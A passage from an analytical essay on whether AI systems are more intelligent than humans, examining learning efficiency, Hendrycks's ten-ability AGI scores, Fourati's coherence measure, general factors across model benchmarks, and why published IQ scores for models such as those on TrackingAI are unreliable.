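The objection from learning is that the models need far more text than people do. A 13-year-old has heard or read about 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns, whereas a language model learns from the quantity of data.

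One reply to Chollet is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed only a year. That is true, but most people would call the faster learner more intelligent, and so would Chollet. The reply works only if intelligence means the level of skill a system has reached, which he denies.

A better reply is that a model also learns after training. It can pick up a new notation or an unfamiliar game from a few examples in the conversation, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Its slow training could then correspond partly to human evolution and only partly to childhood. But the model loses much of this quick learning when the conversation ends, which weakens the reply.

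A commenter at Leiter Reports extends the objection to other resources. Language models have access to far more data, memory and energy than any person, so he suggests comparing them with a human on the same budget of energy and space. He likens comparing them without that limit to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. His proposal is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, but it is irrelevant to whether AI can do a job better than people can, although a machine that costs too much to run won't be used for many jobs.

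The paper also dismisses hallucination, language models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently, too quickly. It argues that hallucination is becoming less common and that people have false memories and biases too. Freschi replies that the models make completely different types of mistakes from ours. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and we could check this against her actual errors, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. An expert who knows when to say "I don't know" is much more useful than one who is right equally often but always sounds certain. So if the models' errors are harder to predict than people's, an equal error rate doesn't make them equally able.

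### Real thought and imitation

The philosopher Edward Feser has a more sweeping objection to tests of behaviour. He compares an intelligent machine to stage magic. A conjuror may fool the whole audience, but he hasn't done real magic, because the trick works in some other way. Likewise, Feser argues, a computer that imitated thought perfectly would only be imitating it. Its symbols have meaning because people give them meaning, and manipulating them faster or more cleverly doesn't change this.

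The paper offers a partial reply from everyday practice, where we don't require other people to prove that their thoughts are more than a convincing display. Feser can say that we know from our own case that humans think, and that we reasonably extend this to other creatures like us. His argument and Maudlin's false fruit therefore both lead to a dispute about how closely a system should have to resemble a human being before we trust what we see.

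However, unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated proof is a real proof, and a mathematician can check it without knowing whether its author understood it. Most of what people mean by capability is like the proof in this respect. If a machine wrote better proofs, legal briefs and business plans than anyone alive, Feser could consistently deny that it had ever had a thought, but it would still put mathematicians, lawyers and consultants out of work.

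## Whether uneven abilities add up to general superiority

Even if we judge a machine only by its results, we can't say whether it is smarter than people until we choose a rule for combining its strengths and weaknesses. For example, a system might beat every living mathematician at proofs but be unable to remember what it did yesterday, which a child can do.

Researchers call this pattern of abilities a jagged profile. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, suggested that the best models of the time were a "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to tell where the models work (quoted in Willison, 2025).

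If a system were better than people at every task, it would rank higher under any sensible rule for combining the scores. If each is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 10 at memory, and a person scores 50 at both. They tie when the two abilities count equally, but giving slightly more weight to mathematics puts the machine ahead, while giving slightly more to memory puts the person ahead.

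### Ten abilities with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Almost all major IQ tests that psychologists give individually now follow it. The team chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and adapted tests designed for people. A system that scores 100 per cent matches a well-educated adult and counts as an AGI.

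| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for sorting cards by a rule it had to infer from being told "right" or "wrong". Neither GPT-5 nor the other model tested earned any marks for avoiding invented facts.

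GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. It would score 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent, on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning alone, but only 8 out of 30, or 27 per cent, on the three kinds of memory. The team chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accepts that other weightings could be reasonable.

Each ability also has a maximum score. A model that proves theorems no human can prove gets the same 10 points for mathematics as an adult who is good at calculus. So even a perfect total couldn't establish that a system is superhuman, though a low total can count against that claim.

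These results are also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would probably do better, at least on reasoning, since it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The 57 per cent score is for GPT-5 and is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

### The missing memory

The worst gap was in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has just learned. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, and that text is gone when the session ends. An accountant who teaches the model her firm's new balance sheet format on Monday therefore has to teach it again on Tuesday.

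Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long context window, or by having it save notes and load them into the next session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

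The workarounds for models' poor memory have probably gone further than expected. METR's estimate for Astra is about 40 hours of skilled human work, although on self-contained software tasks. If a model with good notes finishes the job, it hardly matters to the employer that the model would have forgotten everything without them. But notes preserve facts much better than they preserve skill. A violinist who lost all the benefit of her practice overnight could not get it back by reading a description of her lessons.

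The obvious solution, letting the model keep adjusting its parameters as it works, is hard to carry out. A physicist commenting on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, explains that a model training on new material tends to lose what it learned from the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid this during training by carefully mixing and scheduling the data, which they can't do with the material a model encounters in use. Hendrycks's team suggests a separate module that would keep adjusting the model in response to experience. Bostrom's comparison of AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job suggests the problem was still unsolved in 2026.

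### How much a zero should cost

Hendrycks's team warns that its total score can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent overall despite scoring zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. The team therefore recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the formula instead. He objects that an average lets a strength make up for a weakness, however severe. His alternative uses a family of averages,

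M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how much a weak score hurts. At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) for p between −1 and 1:

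½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

A system that scores 57 on all ten abilities and one that scores 63.3 on nine and zero on the tenth both have an ordinary average of 57. The first system's geometric mean is also 57, but the second's is zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero.

On Fourati's measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (The published score for GPT-5 is 57, but he uses 58.) He adds that 24 per cent is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. That agreement is weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal the percentage of general intelligence achieved.

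The final score of 24 has a bigger problem. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from breaking down. If he had used 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would have been 39 and the final score about 36, so a third of that score could depend on the number chosen to represent no ability.

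The measure is also extremely sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, while its geometric mean would jump from the 16 he gives GPT-5 to about 55. That jump might be right if the lack of lasting memory is holding back everything else, but this depends on how the abilities work together, which we can't determine by choosing an exponent.

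Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. None of the 17 tested whether a model retains information between sessions. Leaving out a model's worst ability raises its score far more under his measure than under a simple average. Fourati acknowledges that any total score is only as good as the tests it includes.

### Whether abilities rise together

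Psychologists faced a similar problem with people and found a partial answer. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for this tendency. It typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Quite different sets of tests produce almost the same factor, and it predicts job performance, education and health.

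The reason the tests correlate is less clear. They might all depend on one underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Or each test might draw on many small processes, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. Either way, one number summarises a good deal about how people differ.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same amount of variation, then found the weighted sum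 of scores that captured the most variation overall. It captured 90 per cent, far more than g does in people.

Some of this is just progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend linked to release dates, the factor still explained 77 per cent.

The "fall" in his title is less convincing. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80 per cent among those released by September 2024, and 64 per cent after that. He suggests that reasoning models began to specialise. But the last figure comes from only four models, as he points out, and when he added models one at a time in order of release, the factor always explained at least 90 per cent of the variation.

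Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without specialisation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so the remainders nearly cancel out for each model and must be negatively correlated on average. If they were otherwise unrelated and equally variable, the average correlation would be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The benchmarks may still fall into real groups, but the negative average isn't evidence that they do.

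Larger samples support a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which one factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It concludes from this that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

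*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that a general factor in models has nothing in common with g in people. It attributes the models' factor to correlations in the training data, model design, prompt wording and how software splits text into pieces. The paper presents this as a theorem but doesn't prove it. Its more modest point, that the same statistical pattern can have different causes in people and machines, is sound.

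A general factor only describes how models differ from one another, so it can't show how they compare with people. If every model scores zero on a memory test, the scores don't vary and the test drops out of the analysis. Models could therefore have a very strong general factor and still all share the same severe weakness. The factor makes it likely that a model that beats other models at mathematics will also beat them at science, but not that it will outperform human scientists, so it doesn't support Wang's inference from the Riemann hypothesis to every other field.

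### The case against a single scale

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He points out that nobody has a scientific way to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is hopeless at most of what we care about. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of mind that differ from ours, without any of them being "above" us.

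He is right that the phrase needs a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results, but it can still be meaningful. The decathlon has ten very different events, and athletes agree on who won because they agreed on the scoring table beforehand. If one athlete won all ten events, they could agree on the winner without the table.

Kelly thinks no machine will do this because engineers always face trade-offs. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is a good argument when the budget is fixed, but when the budget keeps growing, a system can improve at everything at once. The strong positive correlations between benchmarks suggest that language models mostly have. Some trade-offs also matter very little in software, since a model that is bad at long division can call a calculator.

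Kelly also denied that there was any evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, as opposed to the resources that go into it. When he asked Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each added level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. This reply largely concedes Kelly's point, because it means that exponential growth in resources produces only steady gains in intelligence. METR's time horizons have since shown exponential growth, but only in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

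### Three rules and three systems

We can test possible rules for general superiority by applying them to systems whose abilities we know fairly well. One rule averages the abilities, another uses only the weakest, and the strictest requires the system to be better than people at every task.

| System | Average | Weakest ability | Better at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Superhuman on board games, near zero on a broad list | Fails | Fails |
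| A market, without its traders | Superhuman at coordinating production, near zero on a broad list | Fails | Fails |
| A market, with its traders | Beats any individual | Beats most individuals | Nearly passes |
| A model with no lasting memory | Could pass | Fails | Fails |

An average score depends heavily on which abilities are tested. AlphaZero is superhuman if the list has only Go, chess and shogi, but it would score close to zero on the ten abilities that Hendrycks's team uses. An average is even easier to distort if the score for each ability has no maximum. A pocket calculator that does arithmetic a million times faster than a person could then earn enough points to make up for not doing anything else.

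A market is a harder case because it isn't clear what belongs to it. Prices coordinate miners, loggers and factory workers who have never met, and together they make pencils that none of them could make alone. If the market is only prices and exchange, it can't read or hold a conversation. If it includes the people, it can do nearly anything that any of its members can do, so it beats any individual under almost every rule, but few people would call it a superhuman mind. Anyone who announces that AI has surpassed us therefore has to say whether "AI" means one model or many, and whether "us" means one person or all of us together. Agüera y Arcas announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which he co-wrote, argues that the question of whether AI is smarter than humans is badly framed because human intelligence is already collective.

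Suppose a model equals the best people at nine of the ten abilities but can't retain anything it learns. Its average is excellent, but the weakest-ability rule gives it zero, which is too harsh. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost almost all ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. He clearly had some intelligence, though he could not have run a business or a laboratory. The every-task rule is harsher still, because it implies that people aren't smarter than squirrels if squirrels are better at finding buried acorns.

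How much a gap in ability matters depends on whether a job needs all the abilities at once. A mathematician who works with Claude can remember last week's failed approaches and choose the next problem, so the pair can benefit from Claude's strengths without being held back much by its poor memory. A system that runs a research programme by itself for two years also has to remember what it has tried, and a serious gap there would limit everything else it does.

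Superhuman general capability requires outperforming people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system could be worse than people at judging musical rhythm and still meet the standard. A weakness in memory would matter more, because most work that lasts longer than a few days depends on it.

### Human-level reasoning at machine speed

Noah Smith, an economist, argues that today's AI is superhuman because of its combination of abilities. He made the argument in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, which he published on his blog in early 2026 and Asia Times republished. In his account, computers in 2021 already had superhuman speed and memory but couldn't understand language or recognise complicated patterns. Language models added roughly human-level versions of those abilities. Smith argues that the resulting system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, has expert knowledge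 of every subject at once, and never needs to sleep.

He accepts that AI's intelligence is uneven, but says ours is too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and his rabbit has better hearing. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent, and our weaknesses didn't stop us from taking over the planet.

He is right that combining ordinary reasoning with great speed can produce results that no person could match. In one of his examples, an AI system connected to an automated laboratory tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. Because the system could try so many combinations and the laboratory measured which ones worked, it found good ones without needing better judgment than a biologist about any single combination.

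Making many attempts helps a fast AI system only if its answers are easy to check. Nobody can try thousands of versions of a court judgment or a company's strategy and keep the best. Extra attempts also don't help if the system makes the same mistake every time, even if it runs 6,000 times.

Smith's comparison with animals also isn't enough to support his conclusion. Rabbits hear better than we do, but this matters very little because hardly any human work depends on hearing that well. Smith himself treats long-term memory as more important. He bets that AI could defeat humanity today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, capable robots, and automated production of everything it needs. So he thinks current systems lack abilities that would matter a great deal in a contest with us.

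He also suspects that people may already be close to the best possible at intuition, judgment and drawing conclusions from sparse data, in which case AI might never greatly exceed us at them. Chollet says something similar about intelligence in general in a post that Smith quotes in a later essay on Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. He adds that the smartest people haven't reached that limit, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and unlimited working memory.

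If Smith is right about this ceiling, AI may never be a superintelligence in the usual sense, but a system that only equals us at judgment could still do far more work than we can. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls something close to this "speed superintelligence", which he defines as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A model that can't learn on the job doesn't meet that definition.

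Several readers made related objections under the original essay on Noahpinion. One said that a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks isn't what people usually mean by superintelligence. Another asked the physicist, who had been working on a project with GPT-5.2 for months, why a scientist with access to a superintelligence would still be working instead of telling it to do his job. The physicist answered that the model could do some things in minutes that would take a doctoral student days, but it also made assumptions no human would make and still needed close supervision.

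## Why IQ scores for AI systems are unreliable

IQ is the one measure of mental ability that most people know, and people have been publishing IQ scores for AI models since 2023. In April 2026, one website gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro an IQ of 150. That score is much weaker evidence of very high general ability in a model than in a person, because a person with an IQ of 150 tends to be good at much more than the puzzles on the test.

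### What the number means

An IQ is a rank among people. The makers of a test first give it to a norm group, a large sample chosen to represent some population. They then convert each person's raw score X into

IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − μ)/σ,

where μ is the norm group's average score and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115, and someone three above has 145.

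IQ scores follow a bell curve, so each score corresponds to a share of the population. About one person in 6 scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 2,300 above 150. With more than 8 billion people in the world, about 3.5 million should be able to match a score of 150, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score isn't superhuman even if we take it at face value.

An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, one person in 76 billion would score that high, and 76 billion is about nine times the world's population. No test could establish such a score by comparing people. The third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, had a norm group of 2,450 Americans. In a group that size we would expect three people above 145 and probably nobody above 160. A tester can only extrapolate higher scores from the curve, because the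 norm group probably included no one who scored that high.

*AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* claims that the leading models of 2025 would score the equivalent of 195 or more, and calls this superhuman. On the bell curve, about one person in 8 billion would score that high, which is roughly one person alive today. The page acknowledges that norms based on ordinary people make extreme scores hard to interpret. In fact, if a model beat everyone in the norm group, we would have no way to tell whether it deserved 165 or 195.

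### How TrackingAI tests models

Many of the IQ scores people quote for AI systems come from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two tests: Mensa Norway's public online test and an "Offline Test" whose questions the site doesn't publish.

The Mensa Norway test has 35 visual puzzles. A typical puzzle of this kind shows a grid of shapes with one missing. The test-taker must work out the rule (for instance, that the shape rotates a quarter turn at each step) and choose the shape that completes the grid.

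When Lott first gave such puzzles to AI models, they all failed. But he noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about an image it had misread. So he put all 35 puzzles into words, trying to describe each one so exactly that a smart blind person could draw it (*AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024). GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers, for an IQ of 85. That same month, March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 became the first model to pass 100.

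Scores rose quickly after that. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, better than nine out of ten people. In April 2025, o3 scored 136, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 147, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports the score of 150 from early April 2026. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

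TrackingAI averages each model's seven most recent attempts. If a model refuses to answer, the site repeats the question up to ten times. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that models without vision get the puzzles in words, while models with vision get the original images. The site has tested several models both ways, and Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists the results from April 2026:

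| Model | IQ from words | IQ from images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Six of the eight models did worse when they had to read the images. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 points lower, a drop that would take a person from the top 3 per cent of the population to the bottom 12 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro did better with images, but it scored only 73 when the questions were in words, after scoring 150 earlier in the same month. A person's IQ does not change that much within a month. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the site asked the questions or read the answers.

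People take the Mensa test from images, so only the scores in the right-hand column come from the test that the human norms describe. Lott had a good reason to put the questions into words, since he wanted to separate poor reasoning from poor vision. But a description leaves less for the test-taker to work out, because it includes only the features the writer thought worth mentioning. Someone looking at the picture has to notice that the number of dots matters and the thickness of the lines doesn't.

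Smaller changes of format also affect scores. PsyPost reports on a chatbot whose test results depended on which of three modes its user had chosen, with the balanced mode doing worst. The scores changed again when the researchers had other AI agents criticise the chatbot's first answer and suggest a revision before it made a second attempt. All of these scores belong, in some sense, to the same chatbot, but a single IQ score can't show how they differ.

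### Leaked questions

The Mensa Norway questions are public, and TrackingAI shows how each model answered them. The questions and their solutions may therefore be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A model could then reproduce a memorized answer without solving the question.

Developers could exploit IQ tests long before language models existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet points out that a developer who has seen the questions can solve the general form of the problem and write the solution into the program. The 1960s program ANALOGY worked much like this, and its good results on the questions mostly reflected its programmer's intelligence.

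The gap between scores on TrackingAI's public and unpublished tests looks like the result of contamination. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, GPT-4o scored 95 and 64, o1 Pro 122 and 107, and Llama 4 Maverick 106 and 97.

However, the unpublished test may be harder, as CryptoSlate describes it. If the scoring doesn't fully allow for the extra difficulty, every model will score lower on it, whether or not it has seen the public questions. The version of o1 Pro that read the images scored 97 on the unpublished test and 86 on the public one, which contamination can't explain. To find out how much of the gap is due to leaked questions, someone would have to give both tests to the same group of people and check whether their scores differ too.

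### Too few questions

The test has 35 questions, and Lott found that near the bottom of the range each is worth about three IQ points. If that holds all the way up, 13 correct answers give 85, which was GPT-4's score, and a perfect paper gives about 151. GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 is therefore about as high as the test can go, and a much more capable model would get almost the same score.

Human adults would have the same problem with a test for apes. Cremieux, a blogger who writes about intelligence testing, says adult humans would get everything right on a set of tasks that psychologists designed for primates. The results would show that we can do what apes can do, but not how far ahead of them we are.

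The scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose a model can solve 90 per cent of puzzles of this kind. On any set of 35, it will typically finish within about two questions of its expected score, or roughly five IQ points either way. Averaging seven attempts at the same 35 puzzles doesn't remove this error, because the model may happen to be good or bad at those puzzles. So the difference between Grok's 145 and Gemini's 141 means very little. CryptoSlate notes that TrackingAI published no margins of error.

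Low IQ scores mean something different for AI systems than for people. Lott calculated that random guessing scores 63.5 on the public test. GPT-4o scored 64 on the unpublished test, so if the two tests use similar scales, it was probably doing little better than guessing. For a person, an IQ of 64 is in the range of mild intellectual disability, and few people with that score could write the essays and computer programs that GPT-4o was producing for its users every day.

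### A high score on half a test

Full IQ tests use many kinds of task to measure how a person does in general, but machines often can't do all of them. When the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the Wechsler test in 2023, he used only five of its eleven parts: vocabulary, general knowledge, similarities, everyday comprehension and arithmetic. He left out the five nonverbal parts because ChatGPT had no eyes, ears or hands, and also omitted the part on repeating strings of digits.

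In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, Roivainen reports that ChatGPT got the maximum score on two of the five parts of the test, and he estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Among people, verbal IQ closely tracks IQ on the full test, so by human standards ChatGPT seemed very intelligent in general. Yet it couldn't answer a simple riddle: "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?" It said it would need to know which Sebastian he meant.

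Roivainen's example shows why the norms matter, though a single riddle proves little and the ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. A psychologist can infer a person's full IQ from half a test because, in the norm group, people who did well on one half also did well on the other. The norm group included no machines, so it provides no evidence about whether a machine with a large vocabulary can also assemble a jigsaw.

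The digit-span section of an IQ test is meant to measure short-term memory, and most people struggle beyond seven or eight digits. A language model can often copy a much longer string from its input, so it would score very high on short-term memory even though it would retain nothing of the conversation after the session ended.

TrackingAI's tests are narrower than Roivainen's because they consist only of pattern puzzles. These puzzles are still informative about people, because they are closely related to the g factor, but they may not be as informative about machines.

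### Right answers, wrong form

Scoring can also go wrong. Mohan Reddy's *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, from November 2025, tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of ability. Reddy scored every answer twice, once by checking whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by having another language model judge whether it contained the right idea, whatever its wording.

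On quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 97 per cent when graded by the judge and 28 per cent when graded by exact match. One of Reddy's examples shows how this can happen. A model asked for the capital of France replies with a sentence that names Paris and adds some history. The expected answer is the single word "Paris", so the model gets no marks under exact matching, though a human examiner would have marked it correct.

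The conversion to IQ made the scores less reliable. Reddy used two standard statistical methods. One compares the total score with the human average, and the other also accounts for each question's difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash got an IQ of 121 from the first method and 81 from the second. GPT-5 got 100 from both, even though the judge had rated its answers higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's on all four abilities.

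Reddy's study is too weak to support the conclusion that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. On the knowledge questions, every model got 100 per cent for exact matches, while the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. An answer that matches exactly must contain the right idea, so these scores are hard to believe, and they also contradict the example about Paris. The most likely reason is a mistake in the scoring. The results do show that a tester's choices can move a model's IQ by 40 points, which is the difference between a bright student and someone who struggles at school.

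### Whether the test measures the same thing

Better questions and scoring would fix most of these faults, but not the most fundamental one, which is that a test can measure one thing in people and another in machines. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the groups being compared.

They usually begin with a simple model of how someone answers a question:

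Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Xᵢ is the person's score on question i, and ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, which nobody can observe directly. The constant αᵢ reflects how easy the question is. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the ability affects the score, and εᵢ covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a careless mistake.

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if people with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the model, this means that every question has the same α, λ and spread of ε in both groups. Equal scores then indicate equal ability, but they may not if the condition fails.

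Cremieux gives the example of two groups taking the same test after one of them has seen the answers. That group's scores reflect memory, while the other group's reflect intelligence. Something similar happened when students took a medical school admission test twice. Their first scores were related to their intelligence and predicted their grades three years later, but their second scores were related much more to memory and didn't predict their grades. The test was measuring something different the second time, even though the questions were of the same kind.

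After Lott published his ranking in 2024, Cremieux tried to check whether such puzzles measure the same abilities in the same way for people and Claude 3 Opus, a property called measurement invariance. He took 26 pattern puzzles from an earlier study of human test-takers, described them in words as Lott had done, and gave them to Claude 50 times.

He began with the human results, combining the 26 questions into eight small bundles to make the statistics more stable. He then tested whether a single ability could explain how people did on all eight. A single ability fitted the results very well, with every bundle's loading between 0.77 and 0.90, so the puzzles appeared to measure one thing in people.

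Comparing the loadings required fitting the same model to Claude's answers, which was impossible because Claude gave almost the same answers all 50 times. Loadings describe how scores on different questions rise and fall together, so the model can't estimate them when the scores hardly vary. Cremieux suggests that 50 runs of Claude may be more like one person taking the test 50 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like 50 people.

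So he used a cruder comparison, between the percentage of people who got each question right and the percentage of runs in which Claude did. The people were in four groups with different amounts of training in how such puzzles work, and questions that were easy for one group tended to be easy for the others. But there was essentially no relationship between the questions that people found easy and the ones that Claude got right.

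Suppose 90 per cent of people solve question A and 20 per cent solve question B. If Claude always solves B and never solves A, it gets one mark out of two. That is an ordinary score for a person, but very few people would get it by solving only B.

The difference in format doesn't seem to explain why Claude's results differed from people's. Claude had read descriptions, while the people had looked at pictures, so Cremieux gave the descriptions to 36 people he recruited on the chat service Discord. Their results resembled those of the other humans and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

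This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. With only 26 questions, a correlation of −0.08 could easily arise by chance even if the true figure were as high as 0.3. The analysis also covers only one model, which has since been replaced by several newer generations, and a model that solves nearly every puzzle could hardly show the same pattern. Cremieux himself says his results don't prove that human and machine intelligence can't be compared.

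His analysis doesn't support his further prediction that future gains on IQ tests will reflect specific skills and not "true reasoning". A system could reason well even if the things that are difficult for it differ from those that are difficult for people, just as a chess program can easily calculate 20 moves ahead. But his analysis does imply that we can't assume Claude has everything else that a person with the same score usually has.

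*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case against giving human tests to AI systems. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it among its 2026 papers. The paper uses a personality test, not an IQ test, as its example. One statement on the test, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, which means that open-mindedness explained 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the variation in their responses. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only 6 per cent of the variation.

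They ran into Cremieux's difficulty as well, and had to drop 18 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They therefore ask whether researchers should treat a model as an individual or a population, and say nobody has a settled answer. If a model is an individual, a proper test of measurement invariance needs a representative sample of models. But it isn't clear what such a sample would represent, because thousands of models are variations on a few originals.

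They compare giving an IQ test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a robot has no pulse, and we wouldn't conclude from a reading of zero that it was dead. The comparison is a good one for the inference from a score to an underlying trait, but it is less fair to the score itself, because the model really did solve the puzzles it got right. It could be true that o3 solved more of these puzzles than 98 per cent of people would, even if it has no clear meaning to say that o3 is more intelligent than 98 per cent of people.

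### A standard deviation a year

In 2025, Sam Altman said that AI was gaining roughly one standard deviation of IQ (15 points) a year. He meant this as a rough impression, not a scientific finding.

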